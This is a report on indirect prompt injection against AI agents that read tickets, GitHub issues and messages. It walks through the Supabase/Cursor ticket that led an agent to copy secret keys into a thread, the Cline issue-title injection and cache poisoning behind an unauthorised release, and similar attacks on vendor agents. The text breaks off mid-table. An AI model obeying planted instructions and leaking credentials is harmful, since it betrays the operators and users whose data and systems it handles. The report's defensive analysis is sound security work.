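# Prompt injection in AI assistants that act on tickets, alerts and messages: documented cases and their limits

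## How an assistant that reads tickets, alerts and messages can be given orders by strangers

Prompt injection is text that gets a language model to follow an instruction its operator or user did not give. The operator is the company that sets the model up for a job, and the user is the person who gives it work. The problem has become common because companies now connect language models to their operational text, meaning tickets, alerts, error reports, log entries, emails and messages. Outsiders write much of that text. Any customer can file a support ticket, and anyone who knows the address can send an email. The attack is called indirect prompt injection when the assistant comes across the planted instruction in such text while doing its work.

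### An assistant and its morning's tickets

A software company's support staff might have an assistant with access to the ticket system, the customer database and the form for sending replies. An employee asks it to go through today's tickets and answer the easy ones. The language model inside the assistant only produces text, so it cannot open a ticket by itself. Instead, it writes a structured request to run a named program with certain inputs, such as a ticket search with today's date. Ordinary software around the model runs the search and adds the results to the text the model has to work from. The model then writes either another request, such as one to look up the account behind ticket 14, or a finished reply. This process repeats until it has gone through all the tickets.

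Each action the assistant takes through a connected program is a tool call, and an assistant that can make tool calls is an agent. Researchers often define agents more narrowly. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026), for example, also requires an agent to keep track of its situation over many turns and to plan toward a goal. The broader definition is enough here because the attacks described depend on the assistant's tools.

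Many of these connections now follow one standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released in November 2024. Anthropic explained in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that every new data source had previously needed its own custom connection. It released MCP with ready-made connectors for Slack, GitHub, Google Drive and Postgres databases, among others. By May 2026 the US National Security Agency was calling MCP the de facto standard and warning that its spread had outpaced the work on its security (*Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, 2026).

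Under the protocol, a program called an MCP server offers a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it takes. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), describes tools as "model-controlled", which means that the model can find and call them based on its own judgment of the situation. The specification also recommends that a person be able to refuse any call, usually through an approval prompt, which asks the person to confirm an action before the agent takes it. However, this is only a "should", while many of the document's other rules are "musts", and the NSA noted that some implementations have no way to build in such approvals.

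### One stream of text

By the time the model reaches ticket 14, its input contains the operator's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the employee's request and whatever the customers wrote. The people who wrote these passages have very different authority over the assistant, but the model receives all the text together. Willison (2025) wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, "Everything eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", which are the fragments of words that a model processes. Developers can label the customers' text as data and train the model to give the operator's text more weight. Both measures make the model less likely to follow a customer's instructions, but the labels are only more tokens in the same sequence, and how much weight the model gives them depends on training and chance.

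Suppose that a support ticket opens with a complaint about an invoice, then asks any AI assistant processing it for the contact details of the company's largest customers. A human support worker would know at once that the sender has no right to that information. The model may also ignore the request, or it may treat it as part of its task, query the database and put the answer in a reply to the person who filed the ticket. As Willison stresses, language models do not do exactly the same thing every time, so an attempt that fails today may succeed tomorrow with the same wording.

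Early concern about prompt injection focused on direct attacks, in which the user types an instruction against the operator's wishes, for example to make a chatbot reveal its hidden instructions. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker is someone other than the user. They gave the first systematic account of it, with a taxonomy of threats that includes data theft, fraud and emails that spread themselves from one assistant to the next. They also tested the attack on their own applications built on GPT-4 and on public products. One of these was Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could read the web page open beside it in the Edge browser. Instructions on that page affected the chatbot even when the user could not see them.

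Those products are now out of date, but the taxonomy's distinction between passive and active delivery applies well to operational text. An attacker can deliver planted text passively, by leaving it on a web page for a search to fetch, or actively, by sending it to the victim. Greshake and colleagues gave email as their example of active delivery, and tickets and error reports work the same way. The attacker does not need anyone to find a particular page, because the company has set up an assistant to read whatever comes in.

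The terminology is not quite settled. Willison, who coined "prompt injection", uses the term only for attacks that exploit the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. When an attacker directly tricks a model into producing something embarrassing, such as a recipe for napalm, he calls it jailbreaking. He separates the two because developers who confuse them tend to conclude that both are the model vendor's problem and not their own.

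### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named the attack after SQL injection, a much older one. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. A badly written website builds its queries by pasting whatever a visitor typed into a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL into the surname box can rewrite the command. The well-known remedy is a parameterised query, in which the website sends the command and the surname to the database separately, so the database never interprets the surname as a command.

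David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be", and that expecting a similar remedy is dangerous. The centre published his piece, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database engine carries out instructions but stores or compares data, so engineers can enforce a boundary between the two. He finds no such boundary in a language model, which only predicts the next token from the text so far. Labels and special training try to add this distinction to a technology that lacks it.

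That argument rests on how current models work, so it does not prove that nobody could build a different kind, and David C hedges it accordingly ("very possible", "a good chance"). He and Willison agree that the cause is the mixing of data and instructions. The disagreement is with readers who assume from the name "prompt injection" that a cure is already available.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires servers to "sanitize tool outputs". Sanitising a database query has a fairly clear meaning, because certain characters cause the damage and a program can neutralise them. It is hard to see an equivalent for ticket 14, where the attack consists of ordinary sentences. A filter can look for known phrases, but David C points out that an attacker has endless ways to rephrase them.

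David C would rather classify prompt injection as another old problem, the confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program that acts on behalf of others and can be made to use its privileges for someone who lacks them. The sender of ticket 14 has no access to the customer database, but the assistant does, and it runs the query. The database allows this because the assistant's account has permission. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check on whose behalf each request comes. A language model cannot make that check reliably because it would have to tell from the text alone whose wishes count, so he calls it "inherently confusable".

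He concludes from this that a prompt injection can, at worst, do whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Actual attackers may achieve less, because they have to work through a model that may misread their instructions or decline to follow them.

Chu reached a similar diagnosis after sorting 116 research papers by the part of the agent they concern. Chu traced every surveyed attack on the layer where agents use tools to a single cause, "principal trust inversion" (a principal is a party on whose behalf an agent acts). The agreement is weak evidence, because one person did all the sorting and the search rules left out nearly all vendor advisories and red-team reports, which are written by people who attack a system to test it. Much of what is known about attacks on working products comes from such documents.

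### The lethal trifecta

An attacker who can give an agent instructions can use it to steal data only if the agent has three things, which Willison named the "lethal trifecta" in June 2025: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to communicate with the outside. The attacker can then plant an instruction in the text that makes the agent fetch private data and send it somewhere the attacker can read it. Sending the data out in this way is called exfiltration.

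People often overlook the route by which stolen data leaves, which need not look like a data channel. A tool that loads an image from a web address can send data out, since the address can contain the stolen text, and so can a link that the user clicks. In the support example, the route is the reply form. A single connector can also provide all three ingredients. GitHub's own MCP server could read issues that anyone may file on a public project, read the owner's private projects, and publish proposed changes where outsiders could see them.

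The trifecta is useful because a company can apply it without knowing how often its model follows planted instructions. Removing any one ingredient prevents this kind of theft, even if the model follows them every time. Vendors seem to have worked on the same principle. Willison listed more than a dozen products in which he had seen the flaw between 2023 and early 2025, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. He reported that the vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave. The models presumably still followed planted instructions about as often as before.

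The trifecta covers only data theft. An agent that deletes records or runs a command at a stranger's request can do damage without exposing any private data. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) attributes the risk to a broader combination of autonomy, access to tools and operational privileges, and lists prompt injection as one of several dangers that follow from it.

Planted instructions can do harm without making an assistant take an unusual action. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that recommend products and services. The attacker was a supplier who could write only the text attached to its own offer and knew nothing about the customer. When planted instructions replaced neutral wording in that text, the rate at which customers approved the offer rose by an average of 77.4 percentage points in one test environment, and by 47.0 and 33.7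 in two others. The assistant gained no new permissions and passed no private data to the supplier. Other language models played all the customers, so the size of the effect on real people is unknown.

### Five conditions and four grades of evidence

The trifecta describes what an agent has. To judge a particular case, one also needs to know what had to happen, and in what order. An attack of the kind described here succeeds only if all of the following hold:

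1. The attacker can write into the channel.
2. The assistant reads the text.
3. The model obeys it.
4. The assistant's permissions allow the act.
5. Nothing stops the act or its payoff.

Anyone can plant instructions in a support ticket, because the form is open to the public. An internal chat would be harder for a stranger to write to. The assistant may never read the planted ticket, since somebody has to set it to work on a batch that includes that ticket. Researchers usually measure how often the model follows the planted instructions. They report this as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker wanted, under the test's own definition. The assistant's permissions depend on how the company set it up, and an account that cannot read the customer table cannot leak it. An employee may also reject an approval prompt, or a network rule may block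 the outgoing message.

The chance that a planted text does harm is the product of the chances of five conditions, each calculated assuming the earlier ones hold. If researchers arrange the other four conditions in a laboratory, an 80% success rate measures only how often the model obeys, and the risk to a given company may be far smaller. A low rate can also understate the risk where an attacker can make many attempts with little effort. Suppose a model obeys one attempt in twenty and an attacker files forty tickets. If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. Real attempts are not independent, because a wording that fails once will often fail again for the same reason, and forty strange tickets may well catch someone's eye.

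Reports of attacks also differ in how much they establish, and it helps to sort them into four grades.

- Argued: someone explains why an attack ought to work. David C illustrates indirect injection with a job applicant who hides an instruction to the screening software in a CV, and he offers it as an illustration only.
- Shown in a built setup: researchers run the attack on a system they put together themselves, as Wang and colleagues did. Many proofs of concept, demonstrations by researchers that an attack works, are of this grade.
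- Shown on a live product or at real organisations: the target is something that people outside the laboratory use, as Bing Chat was when Greshake and colleagues tested it.
- Used by an attacker: someone carries the attack out for real, against a victim who did not agree to it. This has happened, and the case of the coding assistant Cline, further on, is an example.

The conditions and the grades were devised for this report and are not established in the field. A single publication can receive two grades, for example when researchers show on a live product that the model obeys injected instructions but only argue that an attacker could then have emptied the database. The grades don't measure severity, since a real attack may do little harm and a laboratory one may expose a very dangerous weakness.

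### What a CVE and a CVSS score mean

A CVE is a public identifier for a particular software flaw. Security researchers rate how severe such a flaw could be from 0 to 10 using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and news reports often quote these scores. In the current versions, a score of 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical.

The number people quote is usually the CVSS base score, which reflects the innate characteristics of the flaw. CVSS has further metrics for factors that outside events change over time, and for the circumstances of a particular organisation. But the US National Vulnerability Database, which publishes scores for many flaws, does not assess those, according to its *Vulnerability Metrics*. FIRST, the non-profit organisation that owns CVSS, states in a heading of its *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) that the base score "Measures Severity, not Risk".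 A prompt injection flaw with a score of 9.3 could do great damage if someone exploited it, but the score does not measure how likely that is or show whether anyone has ever tried.

Missing information can also raise a score. When a vendor announces a flaw but withholds the details, the database's staff assume the worst case. Under the practice the NVD described in 2024, a flaw with no published details gets a 10.0.

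## A support ticket that exposed a private database table: Supabase and Cursor

In mid-2025 the security firm General Analysis demonstrated that a customer could use a support ticket to get secret keys out of a company's database. The database ran on Supabase, a platform that gives developers a ready-made Postgres database. Supabase had released an MCP server that lets AI assistants query and change these databases, and General Analysis connected it to Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The firm's headline was "Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database". The researchers had built the support system themselves, though some later accounts call the case a breach.

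### From the ticket to the tokens

The system had one table for tickets and one for the messages in them. A third table, `integration_tokens`, held API keys, the secret codes with which a company's software logs in to other services. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the core of the firm's account, and Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* fills in the database side. The attack ran as follows:

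1. The attacker, posing as an ordinary customer, files a ticket. Its text addresses the assistant in Cursor by name, tells it to read `integration_tokens` and asks it to add the contents to the same ticket as a new message.
2. A developer asks Cursor to list the latest support tickets.
3. The agent looks up how the database is organised and fetches the messages, including the attacker's.
4. The agent runs a query that reads every row of `integration_tokens`, then a second one that inserts those rows into the ticket thread.
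5. The attacker refreshes the ticket page and reads the keys.

The developer's request was routine and had nothing to do with the tokens. The attacker interacted with the database only through the public form.

Accounts differ on who was using Cursor. Tansive's *Runtime Defense Against Prompt Injection in Supabase MCP*, a post by the creator of an open-source tool for running agents, describes support staff using it, while Willison and Pomerium describe a developer. The difference matters because a support worker's own database role could not have read the table of keys.

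### Row-level security and the key that bypasses it

A company usually keeps all its customers' messages in one table, so a customer with permission to read the table could read everyone else's messages. Row-level security, a Postgres feature, lets a developer prevent this by attaching a policy to the table, for example that customers may see only the rows with their own customer number. Postgres applies the policy to every query from a customer, however the query is worded.

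Some programs, such as an overnight billing job, need every row. Supabase provides a key for them called `service_role`. According to an answer on Supabase's site, the key maps to a database role with the attribute BYPASSRLS, which makes Postgres skip the row policies. Only trusted software is supposed to hold the key, and Supabase warns developers never to expose it to customers.

Pomerium sets out the rights in the demonstration:

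- The customer used a role that could only create that customer's own tickets and messages.
- The support worker used a role that could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables.
- The developer's agent used `service_role` and could run any query on any table.

The agent therefore broke no database permissions. Its role could run both queries, and Postgres had no policy to apply to them. The key never left the developer's tools, but the customer was able to use it through the agent, as in the confused deputy problem that David C describes. If a support worker had given the same ticket to an agent limited to the support role, the first query would have failed.

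Supabase and its critics have argued over whether the MCP server "bypasses" row-level security. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) says that it does not and that the policies "remain fully enforced", but adds that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did in this case. Both sides are describing the same fact, which is that row-level security worked as designed but gave no protection because the agent used a role that the policies do not cover.

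### How much of the headline the demonstration supports

General Analysis extracted one table. The agent's key would have allowed the same query on any other table, so "entire" fairly describes what the permissions allowed, but nobody demonstrated extracting the whole database. The researchers also knew the table's name. An outside attacker usually would not know it, although an agent that can list the tables might find it for them.

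The demonstration depended on a database that held both secrets and customers' messages, an agent whose key gave it full access to that database, and a thread that the agent could write to and the attacker could read. None of this required an unusual configuration, and Supabase says the researchers used a default MCP server. Willison notes that the documentation already recommended a read-only setting, which would have prevented the second query, but developers had to turn it on.

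Whether the headline should name Supabase is also open to dispute. Supabase argues that the weakness comes from how language models interact with tools and would affect any database. It is right about the cause, but Willison observes that most attacks of this kind need a user to combine several connectors, whereas Supabase's server, like GitHub's, provided all three parts of the lethal trifecta by itself.

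On the scale of evidence set out earlier, this is an attack demonstrated in a constructed setup, though one built from products people use. It shows that the agent in Cursor could obey a planted ticket. It gives no attack success rate and doesn't show how many companies had the same combination of key, tables and thread. The best hint about that comes from Supabase's reply, whose writer says he first wanted to dispute the setup, but then accepted that many "vibe coders", people who build software largely by telling an AI what they want, develop directly on production databases, the live ones that hold real customers' data. This admission doesn't help his company, which makes it more credible, but he gives no figures.

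### Whether anyone lost data

Supabase published its reply on 16 September 2025, about ten weeks after Willison's post, and stated that there had been "no reported incident" of a customer suffering a data leak through MCP. Pomerium and Tansive name no victim in their later accounts either.

This is reasonable evidence that no large theft had come to light by then, but it cannot rule out an undetected one. Supabase had an interest in the answer, and a theft of this kind would appear in the database's records as ordinary queries under a valid key. Tansive adds that the attacker could delete the message after copying the keys. A company that did not log its agent's queries might therefore never discover the theft.

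Retellings have nevertheless presented the demonstration as a real breach. Pomerium, which sells gateways that control what agents may do, calls it an "incident" and a "data leak". *Your AI agent is one poisoned tool away from deploying ransomware*, a post on the developer site dev.to, tells the story in the past tense and calls it "the Supabase breach". Its readers would assume that a real company's keys had leaked.

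### What would have broken the chain

The demonstration met all five conditions for a successful attack, and changing any one of them would have stopped it. Some of these changes are much more practical or dependable than others.

| Condition | How the demonstration met it | A change that would have broken it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker can write into the channel | Any customer could file a ticket | Closing the form to the public, which would defeat its purpose |
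| The assistant reads the text | The developer asked the agent for the latest tickets | Barring the agent with the powerful key from customers' messages |
| The model obeys it | The agent treated the ticket's text as part of its task | A model that ignored the instruction, which nobody can guarantee |
| The assistant's permissions allow the act | `service_role` opened the table of keys | A database role with no access to that table |
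| Nothing stops the act or its payoff | The agent could write where the attacker could read | Read-only mode, or a developer who rejected the queries |

The most dependable of these is the narrower database role, because Postgres enforces it whatever queries the model writes. Tansive's developer tested a similar restriction by replaying the attack with a program between Cursor and Supabase that checked each query against a list of rules. With the rules for an app developer, the program rejected the query for the keys. Under his rules for an operations engineer, who does need the keys, the agent could read `integration_tokens` but not the customers' messages, so it would never see the planted text. This was one person testing his own early-stage tool, and he concedes that ordinary Postgres roles could have enforced the same restrictions.

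Pomerium recommends narrow credentials and read-only mode too, along with four other measures, but concludes that a central gateway is "the only viable architectural choice". Its own recommendations weaken that conclusion, because either narrow credentials or read-only mode would have stopped this attack without a gateway.

According to Supabase's public code repository for the server, read-only mode runs the agent's SQL as a database user that cannot write, and switches off the server's other tools that make changes. Supabase had introduced the mode mainly because people worried that an AI might delete or alter their data. In the demonstration, it would have stopped the agent from posting the keys in the thread, but not from reading them.

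Read-only mode blocks only one way for data to leak. mcp.directory's *Supabase MCP Server*, a guide updated in June 2026, warns that a read-only agent can still repeat secrets in its answer. The answer goes to the developer, so an attacker would need another way to receive it, but coding assistants often have other tools that reach the internet. Supabase calls prompt injection the "number one concern" even in read-only mode.

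How a server enforces the restriction also matters. In August 2025, Datadog Security Labs' *MCP Vulnerability Case Study* described a flaw in a different product, Anthropic's reference MCP server for Postgres, that let the researchers bypass its read-only restriction and run any SQL. Anthropic had retired the server in July, but one package of it was still getting 21,000 downloads a week.

The developer could also have stopped the attack by refusing a query. Cursor normally asks for approval before each tool call, so the attack could work only if someone approved the two queries or had switched approval off. A developer who had asked for a list of tickets would have had good reason to refuse a query on a table of keys. But Supabase expects users to tire of approving calls, and warns that part of a request may be off-screen.

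Supabase's attempts to change the model's behavior were its least dependable measures. It wrapped query results in warnings not to follow commands in them, tested the warnings on weaker models that are easier to fool, and experimented with using other models to detect dangerous text. These measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it", Supabase writes under the heading "Where We Got It Wrong". PolicyLayer's *execute_sql* reproduces the description of the server's SQL tool, which now also includes a warning not to follow instructions in the results.

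### What Supabase advised afterwards

The company's September reply mainly advised developers never to connect AI agents directly to production data. A development database filled with invented or anonymised records would have made the attack pointless, because the keys in it would not have given access to anything. The company also advised developers to keep approval prompts on, restrict the agent's tools and log every query. For those who run the whole system themselves, it suggested a design called CaMeL, in which one model reads untrusted text and a separate one controls the tools.

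Supabase promised further controls, including access tokens limited to particular tools and data, and a "production mode" that would restrict riskier behaviour. It also planned an MCP server that would work through a project's existing row-level security policies. This last change addresses the underlying problem, because an agent acting for a customer would then have only that customer's rights.

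In its May 2026 documentation, Supabase still described the main server as designed only for development and testing, and told developers not to connect it to production. Supabase has since relaxed this advice and now recommends connecting to a production project only when the task requires it, using read-only mode, access to that project alone and the narrowest query that can answer the question. Read-only mode remains optional, and a connection with no project selected can reach all of a user's projects.

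The newer version also describes a confirmation step for SQL that the server classes as destructive. The demonstrated attack read one table and added to another without deleting anything, so it might well have run without triggering this step. Some assistants can also answer such confirmations automatically, and Supabase cautions that a confirmation does not guarantee that a person looked.

Approval prompts don't protect monitoring routines that run unattended, because nobody is there to answer them. Supabase tells developers to give such routines only read-only tools, approved in advance and limited to one project. When a routine would otherwise change something, it should stop and report a recommendation.

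## A GitHub issue title and an unauthorised software release: Cline

On 17 February 2026 an unknown person published an unauthorised version of Cline, an open-source AI coding assistant. For about eight hours, anyone who installed Cline's command-line program also got a second program they had not asked for. The person used a stolen publishing token, a secret code that lets its holder release new versions. The theft probably began with an instruction in the title of a bug report, which an AI assistant that Cline used then followed. Unlike the Supabase demonstration, this attack affected a real company and its users, but the evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

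### From the title to the command line

Cline's developers keep their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a bug by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025 they added a workflow, a job that GitHub runs automatically, which used Anthropic's Claude to sort new issues and write a first reply. Claude ran through a ready-made component called Claude Code Action. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, describes the two settings that made this dangerous: any GitHub user could start the workflow by opening an issue, and Claude could run shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system.

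The workflow built Claude's prompt from a template with blanks for the issue's number, title and author. It filled in the title exactly as the stranger had typed it. In the Supabase case, the planted text arrived as a database query result, but here it appeared inside the operator's own instructions. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) compares this to SQL injection.

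The security researcher Adnan Khan found the weakness in late December and tested it on a copy of Cline's project, using his own Anthropic account. Khan (2026) explains in *Clinejection* that his issue title imitated an error message and told Claude to install a helper program before continuing. The helper's address seemed to belong to Cline but led to a change Khan had made in his own copy of the project. This was possible because GitHub makes changes in such copies reachable through the original project's address. Installing such a package can run a script inside it, so the attacker's code would start before Claude could inspect it.

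Claude obeyed in all of Khan's attempts, but Khan doesn't say how many he made. The result shows that the attack worked easily against that model and prompt, but we can't calculate a precise success rate from it.

### How a shared cache led to the release job

Control of the sorting job gave an attacker little access by itself. The job ran on a temporary machine and could read Cline's code and write to issues, but it could not change the code. The only valuable secret it could access directly was the key to Cline's Anthropic account. The publishing tokens belonged to a different workflow, which released a test version of Cline every night.

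The two jobs shared a cache. Building a program usually requires downloading many components written by other people, and GitHub lets a project save these in a cache so that the next job doesn't have to download them again. Any workflow on a project's main branch can write to that branch's cache, even if the workflow's instructions don't include any caching steps. Cline's nightly job looked for saved components under a predictable label and used whatever it found there.

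An attacker who controlled the sorting job could not overwrite the saved components, because GitHub doesn't allow changes to an existing entry and the job had no permission to delete one. But GitHub deletes the least recently used entries once a project's cache passes 10 gigabytes. The attack, known as cache poisoning, therefore ran as follows:

1. The attacker's code fills the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, and GitHub deletes the genuine components to make room.
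2. The code saves altered components under the label that the nightly job will look for.
3. At about 2 a.m. UTC the nightly job loads the altered components and runs the attacker's code, which can now read the publishing tokens.

GitHub had made this much easier a month before Cline added its workflow. Until 20 November 2025, it cleared oversized caches only once every 24 hours. It then began clearing them immediately, so an attacker could empty and refill the cache during a single run. Khan had also published a tool, Cacheract, that automates the whole technique.

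The nightly tokens could publish the regular version of Cline as well as the test version. Microsoft's marketplace for extensions to its VS Code editor and a rival marketplace, OpenVSX, issue tokens that cover all of a publisher's extensions, and Cline published both versions under one identity. npm, the registry from which developers install the command-line program, can tie a token to one package, but Cline released its nightly and regular versions under the same package name. Somebody who reviewed only the sorting job's permissions would have found them quite modest and missed the danger from the cache and the tokens.

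### Five weeks without an answer

Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He wrote to one of Cline's developers on 8 January and to its chief executive on 18 January, and neither replied. He emailed again on 7 February and received only a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and within 30 minutes Cline had removed the vulnerable workflows and begun to replace its credentials.

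The next day Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. He passed the claim on to Cline, which answered on 11 February that it had replaced every publishing credential and that the old ones no longer worked.

The exposed npm token still worked, however, because Cline's staff had deleted the wrong one. They then checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which showed none active, but the exposed token did not appear on that page. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used it to publish `cline@2.3.0`, a new version of the command-line program.

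The security firm StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes later. According to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026), earlier versions had come from Cline's automated release system with a cryptographic record of their origin, while this one came from an ordinary user account without one. Cline published a clean version, 2.4.0, at 11:23 a.m., then marked 2.3.0 as a version to avoid and revoked the right token.

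Khan had warned Cline that its credentials might still work, and Cline later admitted to him that he was right. The planted title may have started the attack, but Cline could have stopped it before it affected any user, either by acting on the January report or by testing whether the old token still worked.

### What the figure of 4,000 counts

The best-known headline about the case is from the security vendor grith: *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*. The Italian technology site IlSoftware.it repeated it as *Un titolo GitHub ha compromesso 4.000 PC degli sviluppatori*. The number comes from StepSecurity, which counted approximately 4,000 downloads of version 2.3.0.

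The number of affected developers was probably smaller than the 4,000 downloads, because automated build servers and security firms' scanners also fetch packages, and one computer may fetch the same package several times. But 4,000 isn't strictly an upper limit, since a company can download a package once and distribute it to many employees. Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in installations of the extra program that day, according to The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). Nobody seems to have published a count of affected machines.

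The word "compromised" also needs some care, because the extra program was OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent that runs on the user's own computer and can have broad access to files and commands. Cline compared the release with the previous version and found only two changes, a new version number and a line that installed OpenClaw. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* shows the same two changes.

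Rizwan calls OpenClaw legitimate and says it posed no security risk. Likhith calls it particularly dangerous to install, because it includes a background service that survives restarts and can run commands, and because older versions had a flaw with a CVSS score of 8.8. Likhith is right about what OpenClaw can do when running, but Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs said in The Hacker News that the installation did not start the background service, and he judged the overall impact low. The flaw presumably did not apply, because it affected versions before 2026.1.29 and the added line fetched the latest version on 17 February.

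Rizwan also states that nobody accessed or stole user data. The company has an interest in this claim, but the comparison of the files supports it, since the release contained nothing that would collect data. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, records only that Cline found no evidence of exposure.

The vulnerability database OSV has an entry titled *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026), although the entry describes OpenClaw as non-malicious. The two descriptions are consistent because secretly installing even harmless software on other people's computers is an attack. A company that searches such databases for packages to remove would also want to find this one.

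### When the token was stolen

Cline removed the sorting workflow on 9 February, so nobody could have exploited it on 17 February. All that remained by then was a token that someone already had. Snyk writes that an unknown actor "exploited the same flaw" eight days after Khan's disclosure, which wrongly suggests that a criminal read about the weakness and then used it.

The theft almost certainly came before the disclosure too. On 9 February Cline removed the workflow within half an hour and, the same day, stopped its publishing jobs from using the cache. An attacker starting after the disclosure would have had very little time to plant altered components and wait for a nightly run to load them. Khan had also noticed odd failures in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February, and Snyk includes these failures in its timeline.

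Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found what looks like the start of the attack. He used an AI investigation tool to search a public archive of GitHub activity and recovered a deleted issue, number 8904, whose title contained a prompt injection very similar to Khan's. An account called "glthub-actions", with a lower-case L in place of the first "i", opened the issue at 03:51 UTC on 28 January, closed it about five minutes later and changed the title to "user error". The account opened and closed more test issues over the next few days.

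This was twelve days before Khan published anything. But Khan had tested his attack in a public copy of Cline's project, and he confirmed to Bargury that the copy had stayed public "until recently". Bargury concludes that the attacker found the method there. The similarity of the two titles makes this plausible, though Bargury has no direct record of the attacker reading Khan's tests.

A day or so earlier, the same account had been probing a test project that the software company New Relic had set up for bug bounty hunters, who look for security flaws in return for rewards. Bargury argues that the Cline release was probably a researcher's demonstration, because of this earlier activity and the harmless payload. SafeDep also thinks it looks like a proof of concept.

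The anonymous email of 10 February, which Bargury does not mention, may support this reading. A thief who planned to use the tokens would have had little reason to tell the person most likely to get them cancelled. However, the email's author may not be the person who published version 2.3.0, and a serious researcher does not normally install software on strangers' computers to make a point. Khan could not tell whether he was seeing another researcher or a criminal, and The Hacker News reports that the culprit and motive remain unclear. A demonstration seems the most likely explanation, but that conclusion rests on the absence of visible harm and the habits of one deleted account.

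Whatever the motive, the victims were real, so the case belongs in the highest of the four grades of evidence.

### How firmly the injection is tied to the stolen token

Retellings often present the whole chain as settled. grith, for instance, states as fact that the poisoned nightly job gave up all three publishing credentials. The links are actually of quite different strength:

- **The planted title.** The archive contains the issue, with its text and time, so there is little doubt that someone tried the injection on Cline's real project.
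- **Claude's obedience.** Khan showed that the same model obeyed a similar title in a copy of the project. No published log shows what Claude did with issue 8904.
- **The poisoned cache.** The failed nightly jobs had an unusual symptom that Khan recognised from his own tool, Cacheract. He concluded that someone had poisoned the cache, but he could not confirm that they had got in through the issue workflow.
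- **The theft of the token.** SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method. The symptom that Khan recognised appears when the tool's alteration has gone wrong, so it is a sign of tampering and doesn't prove that a token left the machine.
- **The use of the token.** Cline confirms that someone published version 2.3.0 with it.

Bargury's report has a gap in the middle of this chain. The planted title led to a script that the attacker kept elsewhere on GitHub and later deleted. Bargury says in one place that he could not recover the attacker's scripts, but in another he marks one as recovered. He also gives an internet address that the account used to receive data, but he dates its use to 26 January, before the attack on Cline began.

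The case for a connection is still strong. The injection came first, signs of tampering appeared within days in the job that held the tokens, and a stranger then had one of those tokens. Cline's post-mortem explains the incident the same way, although Rizwan describes what an attacker "could" do and produces no record of the theft. The main accounts offer no competing explanation. Prompt injection very probably led to the unauthorised release, but nobody has proved it.

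### What a hostile actor could have published

Whoever published version 2.3.0 could run any command on each computer that installed it. SafeDep points out that the same line could have installed a program that stole passwords or gave the attacker remote control. The release was downloaded about 4,000 times in eight hours. Even if only a fraction of those downloads came from real developers, such a program could have led to serious theft, because developers' machines often hold credentials for their employers' systems.

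The VS Code extension would have been a much more valuable target. Cline had recently celebrated five million installations, and many copies update automatically. The nightly job also held the tokens for that extension, which Rizwan says Cline successfully replaced on 9 February. If the attacker stole all three tokens at the end of January, they had roughly a week to send a harmful update to the extension's users.

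Cline told Khan that requiring a maintainer's approval for regular releases had reduced the exposure. That approval was part of Cline's own release process, which someone with a stolen token could bypass, as happened with the npm release. Cline later checked every release from 21 December to 17 February and found no unauthorised version of the extension.

GitHub's security advisory rated the incident as low severity, but Bargury objected that it was "as high as it gets". The rating is fair for the harm that version 2.3.0 did, though that harm was small mainly because of what the attacker chose to publish. Bargury's objection makes sense as a judgement of the access the attacker had gained.

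### "Comment and Control": the same weakness in three vendors' agents

The problem extends beyond Cline, which had given its workflow unusually generous settings. In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published attacks on three agents that Anthropic, Google and GitHub supply for use on GitHub. He had worked on them with researchers from Johns Hopkins University and called the method "Comment and Control" because the attacker sends orders and receives the stolen data through GitHub's own titles, comments and code changes. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces his account, and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* adds details of the fixes.

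| Agent | Where the planted text was | What the researchers took | The vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed code changes for flaws | The title of a proposed change | An Anthropic API key and a GitHub token | Rated the flaw critical, paid $100, blocked one command and revised the documentation |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action, which handles issues and routine coding | An issue's title and comments | A Gemini API key, which the agent posted in public | Paid $1,337 and added protective instructions to the prompt |
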